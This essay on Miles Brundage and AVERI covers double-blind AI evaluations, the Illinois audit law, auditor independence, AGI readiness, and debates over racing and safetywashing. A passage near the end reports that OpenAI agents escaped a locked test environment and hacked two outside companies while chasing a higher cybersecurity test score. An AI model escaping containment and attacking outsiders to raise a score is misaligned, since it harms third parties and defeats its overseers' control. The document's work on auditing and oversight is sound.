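Even an auditor with a contract and a budget reveals its test questions to the company by sending them through the company's API, and the questions may end up in the training data of later models. The company could give the auditor the model's weights instead, but these are among its most valuable secrets.

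On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test designed to avoid this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to an exam in which a student has already seen the questions. A double-blind evaluation hides the questions from the company and the model's weights from the evaluator.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) did this with a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint before sending anything in.

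Google sent the weights of its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model into the enclave through an encrypted connection, and AVERI sent in encrypted questions on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from a reserve held by MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, is designed to run code only after both sides approve it. AVERI staff then decrypted the model's answers and judged them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

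The test combined three mechanisms from the 2020 list: secure hardware, privacy-preserving machine learning and third-party auditing. Andrew Trask, the 2026 paper's lead author, also co-authored the 2020 report with Brundage. But OpenMined had been developing PySyft since 2017, before that report, and in 2024 it tried a similar method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using GPT-2 and five rows of public data. Other people built the technology. Brundage supported the work as one of the 2026 paper's 30 authors and one of 25 people whom OpenMined thanks for guiding PySyft over the years.

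The protection was incomplete. Ideally, each side can read the other's code, or at least confirm that any hidden parts can't send data out. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything, because Google's model relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace. The enclave was also in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running. An enclave's security depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user, which is less reassuring when the cloud provider also owns the model. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up required more trust in Google, and they plan to revisit it.

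The pilot was useful in showing that two organisations could run such a test with real secrets. But nobody published a score, so the public learned nothing about how safely Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite behaves. "Frontier-class" is also a generous description of a lightweight 2025 model small enough to run on a single chip. The largest models will need many protected chips working together. For now, Trask and his co-authors find that legal agreements and code review are a bigger bottleneck than computing power.

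Even with secret questions, an auditor can't tell whether the company gives its customers the model that was tested, or whether its staff are using a more dangerous one internally. Company-wide audits are meant to check both.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, and Illinois added an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year (quoted in DLA Piper, a law firm, 2026).

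The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before the signing, defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under this text, a company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The company must let the auditor see unredacted versions of its published safety documents, but it can require the auditor to view them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

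The audit checks whether a company complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so an auditor can find that a company complied fully with a lax framework. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is about the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit and at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each. The fine alone is a weak incentive, though a company that cares about its reputation will probably comply anyway.

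AVERI endorsed the bill, but no public document shows that it wrote or changed the audit clause. Some of the clause's features resemble the January paper, such as requiring the lead auditor to sign the report and barring payment that depends on the findings. Other kinds of auditing have similar rules, so the resemblance is weak evidence of AVERI's influence. In January, Brundage and colleagues had recommended that governments require audits when they buy AI. They discussed a broader legal requirement but did not recommend a specific one.

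Others had been pushing for audits too. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had sought an audit rule that was left out of the California and New York laws. State Representative Daniel Didech's separate House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also proposed third-party audits of large frontier developers. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 as it went through the legislature. With lawmakers and two of the largest companies supporting it, the bill might well have passed without AVERI.

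AVERI has a better chance of influencing what the audits contain. The engrossed text requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and his co-authors found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, a first standard for AI evaluators that covers topics such as access and conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants AVERI to help develop a "gold standard". If the gold standard is ready before 2028, auditors in Illinois will have concrete criteria to follow.

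### Who pays the people who check

Brundage left OpenAI partly because he wanted more independence, and AVERI's usefulness depends on outsiders believing it is independent. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a $13 million goal, meant to cover 14 staff for two years. None of the funders AVERI named at its launch is a frontier company, and no donor provides a majority of its money. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models through API credits.

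Free access is hard to avoid, because nobody can test a model without using it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give external evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks. But a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues share the concern that evaluators will be lenient with a company to keep their access. AVERI is less exposed to this pressure than a firm that depends on evaluation contracts for income, but it still needs cooperation from companies such as Google for its pilots.

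Some donors have interests of their own, because they work or used to work for frontier AI companies. AVERI says that none of the donors are executives. Brundage told Kahn that the donors from these companies "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may be true, but many AI experts also own shares in their current or former employers.

The AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, has a more direct interest. Brundage said it donated because it sees the value of audits in checking compliance with standards it is writing. Two of its staff also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls insurers "natural principals for auditing services", meaning suitable clients for auditors. The argument is reasonable, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what its policies cover, and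 the worst AI disasters might far exceed that. The donation is also relevant when weighing the paper's recommendation.

The conflict of interest is greatest when a company pays its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client, even if the fee for the current audit is fixed. Financial auditing firms have limited this risk by avoiding heavy dependence on any one client, often with a threshold of 10% or 15% of annual fees. That would be difficult in frontier AI, where there are only a few potential clients.

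Brundage and his co-authors list several alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy. With a fund or a levy, the companies could still supply the money without choosing who audits them. The 2026 paper doesn't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence about which works best, but Brundage and his co-authors wanted progress by the end of 2026. They would bar companies from paying their own auditors at AAL-3. The Illinois text forbids financial ties between developer and auditor, apart from the fee, but lets the developer choose and pay the auditor.

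## AGI readiness, and whether insiders made the AI race respectable

Brundage's last job at OpenAI was to advise it on AGI readiness. He uses "ready for AGI" to mean able to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". By this definition, a company that handles this year's models well may be unprepared for next year's. His team was working on a scale of AI levels to replace the single threshold that the term AGI suggests.

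Brundage separates OpenAI's readiness, which is its ability to look after more and more powerful systems, from the world's. The world's readiness is its ability to manage those systems, partly by regulating OpenAI and its competitors. Good practice inside OpenAI would not be enough, because a company can't do much about a careless rival.

In October 2024 Brundage concluded that neither the frontier labs nor the world was ready for AGI. He said OpenAI's leaders would hardly dispute this, but that being unready in 2024 didn't mean being off track. In his view, that depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He gave no test for readiness, though, and without one a company can agree that it isn't ready and carry on as before. He said he had told the executives and the board about OpenAI's gaps, but he didn't list them in public.

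### Leaving OpenAI

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving OpenAI. He found it hard to publish on everything he thought important, because the company had become so prominent and so many people scrutinised its output. He considered some limits on publishing reasonable, and had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Finally, he had already given OpenAI much of his advice about its own readiness, and thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

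Journalists suggested other motives for Brundage's departure, all plausible guesses. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that his job had narrowed over the years, from safety testing and current governance questions to superhuman AGI alone. Senior hires such as Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane had taken over some of his policy work, and Meyer suggested that losing the economists as well may have finally prompted him to leave. *End of an Era*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, pointed instead to OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company.

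The parting was friendly on the surface. OpenAI offered to support Brundage's next project with money, API credits and early access to models, without reviewing what he published. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, commented on a draft of Brundage's farewell post. The post is therefore unlikely to contain Brundage's harshest views of the company, and five months later he attacked its account of GPT-2 much more sharply.

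OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Apart from the economists, its members went to various other teams, and Brundage worked with Josh Achiam to move some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, it would be easier to pursue OpenAI's mission from outside. Dispersing the staff may have carried their concerns into more of the company, but it left OpenAI without the group whose main job was to ask whether it was ready for AGI.

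### The charge of hype

In late 2024 Brundage predicted that AI better than people "in nearly every cognitive domain" would almost certainly be built and deployed within the next few years. He called for comprehensive AI regulation in the United States by the end of 2025, if not earlier.

Some critics think this kind of warning is salesmanship. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an online essay about large language models, accuses OpenAI of using the "risk" of AGI to create excitement and push up its valuation. A reader commenting on Obsolete criticized Brundage by name, comparing preparation for AGI to worrying about the safety of nuclear fusion plants. The reader thought he was well-meaning but the wrong person for policymakers to listen to. An online comment is weak evidence of what informed critics believe, but this one clearly states the objection that AGI is far off and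 that fraud and spam matter more now.

Brundage answers that claims of urgency "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry", which is partly why he left OpenAI. Leaving made him more credible, since he no longer worked for a company that gained from the hype. But it did not make his forecast correct, and he lost access to some inside information. He thought public evidence was enough to justify urgency, because the labs' private systems were not far ahead of their released ones.

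He had also changed his mind about forecasting. A few years earlier he had told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, that predicting AI timelines wasn't necessarily the best use of their time. He came to think that most policymakers act only when a problem looks urgent. That belief gives him a reason to stress short timelines, though he says the urgency has to be real and credibly explained. He doesn't always meet that standard. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, a post from February 2026, he tells readers that AI progress is "not even close to hitting any walls", a claim that a graph would have supported better than his assurance.

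The forecast has held up fairly well so far. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI was using AI to speed up its own research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Speeding up research is far from outperforming people at nearly everything, but the "next few years" are not over. Still, "almost certain" was a very confident claim to make in 2024.

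Events in 2026 gave stronger support to his claim that the companies were unready. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

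Some sceptics doubt the speed of AI's effects more than its abilities. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. That estimate fits better with employers adopting AI slowly than with wide deployment, within a few years, of systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work. Brundage's forecast covered deployment as well as invention, so slow adoption would count against it. But if even a sceptic expects AI to displace a tenth of jobs, governments have plenty to prepare for.

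The deadline for regulation passed without the law Brundage wanted. In the February post, he admits that policy is "running well behind" and that the world lost valuable time in 2025. He says lobbying watered down the new California and New York laws, which require a company to publish a safety policy but don't require the policy to be good. In September, Lehane (2026) was still writing for OpenAI, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, about what the company would do "until Congress acts".

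Brundage now hopes to "80/20" the problem, removing perhaps 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that a slower timetable would have allowed. These percentages are figurative. He would concentrate on the worst cases, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon or a takeover by rogue AI, and accept that society will handle many lesser harms badly. He doesn't think disaster is certain. He thinks AI safety is easier than some people claim, that companies have selfish reasons to be at least minimally cautious, and that AI will help with its own governance.

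He was saying when a law was needed, and a country can go without a needed law for a while and be lucky, so missing the deadline doesn't show that he was exaggerating. But this makes such deadlines hard to test, because if nothing terrible happens, he can say that the danger is still growing.

A fairer complaint is that Brundage's farewell gave little detail about OpenAI. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left with a public warning in 2026, Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon offered no emails, examples or proposals. Brundage did offer proposals, asking Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees chip exports. But he was nearly as unspecific as Coxon about what he had seen inside his company.

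### Did safety staff help the race along?

A harsher criticism accepts that the danger is real and says that people like Brundage made it worse. The argument has four parts:

1. Safety and policy staff made OpenAI look responsible.
2. That reputation helped it recruit, raise money or avoid regulation.
3. The extra talent, money and freedom sped up the race to build powerful AI.
4. The staff's restraining effect was smaller than this.

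Most of this criticism is about OpenAI or its safety staff in general. Much of it is in the comments on a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, in which Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about the company. One commenter rewrote the post as a defence of the tobacco company Philip Morris. Another thought the comparison was overstated but said the post worked much like "safetywashing", making a company look safer than it is. Obsolete discusses Brundage by name, but treats his departure mainly as evidence about OpenAI.

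Cautious staff may well have improved OpenAI's reputation. Reporters treated each safety departure in 2024 as a bad sign for the company, which makes sense only if those people's presence had been reassuring. Brundage's teams also produced some of the most visible evidence that OpenAI was being careful, including the red teaming programme and the early system cards.

The effect on recruitment is well supported too. A commenter under Hilton's post recalled that many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety, including a good number of engineers. Brundage similarly wrote in 2019 that OpenAI's nonprofit status had helped attract him and that its new for-profit arm worried him at first. He was reassured partly because the company had taken steps to protect its mission, and partly because so many colleagues had already raised the same concern. Worried employees thus reassured one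 another, which helped OpenAI keep its staff when it added the for-profit arm.

Concern about safety also brought OpenAI some early funding. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, hoping to improve the company's approach to safety, and the deal gave the foundation's chief executive a board seat. The large investors who came later seem to have needed less reassurance about safety. In October 2024 OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, although about half of its safety-focused staff had recently left.

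There is much less evidence that these employees helped OpenAI avoid regulation. The company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, but nothing shows that its safety staff's reputation affected the outcome. Brundage was publicly arguing that companies would not give safety enough attention by default and that regulation could help. Voluntary red teaming may have persuaded some lawmakers that a law could wait, but this would be very hard to trace.

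A former OpenAI employee wrote under Hilton's post that the company had had "a meaningful effect on accelerating AI timelines" and had not adequately considered the downsides. The same person said a common view among staff was that the speed of progress depended mostly on better hardware and research elsewhere. Engineers who joined for safety reasons and then built stronger models clearly sped up AI development, but a policy researcher who studied the risks of those models contributed much less to it, at least directly.

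How much insiders restrained OpenAI is the hardest part to measure. The former employee says that many safety-minded colleagues objected to decisions that would speed things up, and that these disputes were related to many departures. Meyer cites sources who said that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch. When the nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return. Brundage was among the first to sign. Little can be inferred about him from his signature because almost everyone signed, but the episode shows how hard it was to restrain the company's leadership from inside.

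Red teaming made OpenAI's models refuse some dangerous requests, which is a benefit even if it didn't slow the next model. Outsiders can't see which launches the staff delayed or improved. OpenAI also made departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, which gave former staff a strong reason to keep quiet about the arguments they had lost. This practice became public only in 2024.

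The charge is fairly strong against the early bargain between safety-minded people and OpenAI, especially where they supplied engineering talent. It is weaker against Brundage, because no one has shown that his work made OpenAI move faster. He did lend the company his good name for six years, which probably helped it somewhat.

### Whether cautious people should stay

The opposite complaint is that cautious people do harm by leaving. As Obsolete explains the dilemma, an employee who quits and criticises the company puts pressure on it but also discourages other careful people from joining. Little is lost if the leadership will never change its mind, but if it might, the company loses the people who could have persuaded it. A reader of the article who had co-written a book on the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster compared this to BP, which had cut costs until nobody was left who could say no.

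Departures can also add competitors to the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements over safety and other priorities, and the two companies now compete. Brundage went to the nonprofit sector, so his departure didn't create another competitor. He also didn't present it as a protest against OpenAI's safety policies, and he told readers that in "many/most cases" people should work there.

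Brundage's argument for working at OpenAI is about the company's culture. The law settled little about frontier AI in 2024, so much depended on the habits and judgement of the people at each company, and each launch set a precedent. He particularly recommended safety and security jobs, but also research on making models more capable, for people who would use their influence to push for safety. Critics of the race have good reason to object to his recommending capabilities research, since it is certain to make models stronger and the researchers' influence may have no effect.

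In his farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that raising concerns usually has milder consequences than people expect, and that they had an obligation to do it. His own career at OpenAI supports this up to a point, since he stayed six years and was promoted several times. But employees who suffered badly for speaking up are less likely to still be at the company to give such advice. Altman reportedly tried to remove Helen Toner, Brundage's co-author on two megapapers, from OpenAI's board over a paper he thought too critical of the company.

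### Cooperation instead of a race

Brundage had been working on the race problem since well before he left. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety even if all of them would prefer a careful industry. Whether a company cooperates depends on how far it trusts the others and on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will be careful. Being careful is then the better choice when

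*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Here *a* is the company's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. More trust raises *p*. Shared benefits from safe AI raise *a*, and protecting a careful company from exploitation raises *b*. Smaller rewards for cutting corners lower *c*, and a disaster that would hurt everyone lowers *d*.

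In a true prisoner's dilemma, *c* is greater than *a* and *d* is greater than *b*, so cutting corners is the better choice whatever the rival does, and no amount of trust is enough to prevent it. The payoffs have to change, for example through fines or liability. This is a good reason for Brundage to want regulation as well as audits. The 2019 paper also recommended correcting the belief that cooperation is hopeless, working jointly on safety problems, and increasing outside oversight.

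He applies similar reasoning to countries. Altman, Amodei and others have argued that democracies must stay ahead of China. Brundage thinks a zero-sum race makes each side more likely to cut corners on safety and security, and raises the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He expects Western countries to keep a substantial lead. But he thinks China and other autocracies have enough computing power and technical skill to build very capable systems anyway, so winning would not remove the need for an agreement.

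That last point is the strongest part of his case, because it doesn't depend on trusting China. His answer to people who call cooperation naive is weaker. He says they haven't thought the situation through or considered how often countries have cooperated to manage catastrophic risks. But arms control agreements relied on inspection, and nobody can yet check for hidden AI training with the confidence that the United States and China would probably want. Brundage acknowledges that proving compliance without giving away secrets is a major obstacle. He dismisses a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the physics centre, as vague. His own goal, that other countries should not see Western AI as a threat to their safety or their regimes' stability, is not much more precise.

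### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. A saved copy of the signatures in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The total had passed 1,200 a day later, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

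In February, Brundage had urged AI company staff to ask what their employers were lobbying for and to help brief policymakers. The letter resembles what he wanted, but no public document credits him with a part in it, and the hacking incident a week earlier is a more obvious prompt. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and later said the world might have to pace AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, doubted that the industry meant it.

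The Guardian published Brundage's response in August. *Нам нужны тормоза* ("We need brakes", 2026), a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, lists four things he said companies could do without waiting for the government. They could invite auditors and give them access as deep and frequent as a nuclear safety inspector's. They could do more through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that he noted SpaceX, the owner of Elon Musk's AI company, had yet to join. They could fund trials of technology that proves what a set of chips is doing, such as running an existing model rather than training a new one. And they could lobby for laws that reward safety, security and outside scrutiny.

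OpenAI moved towards the last of these in September, when it asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. Lehane, one of the executives who had taken over parts of Brundage's old job, announced the request.
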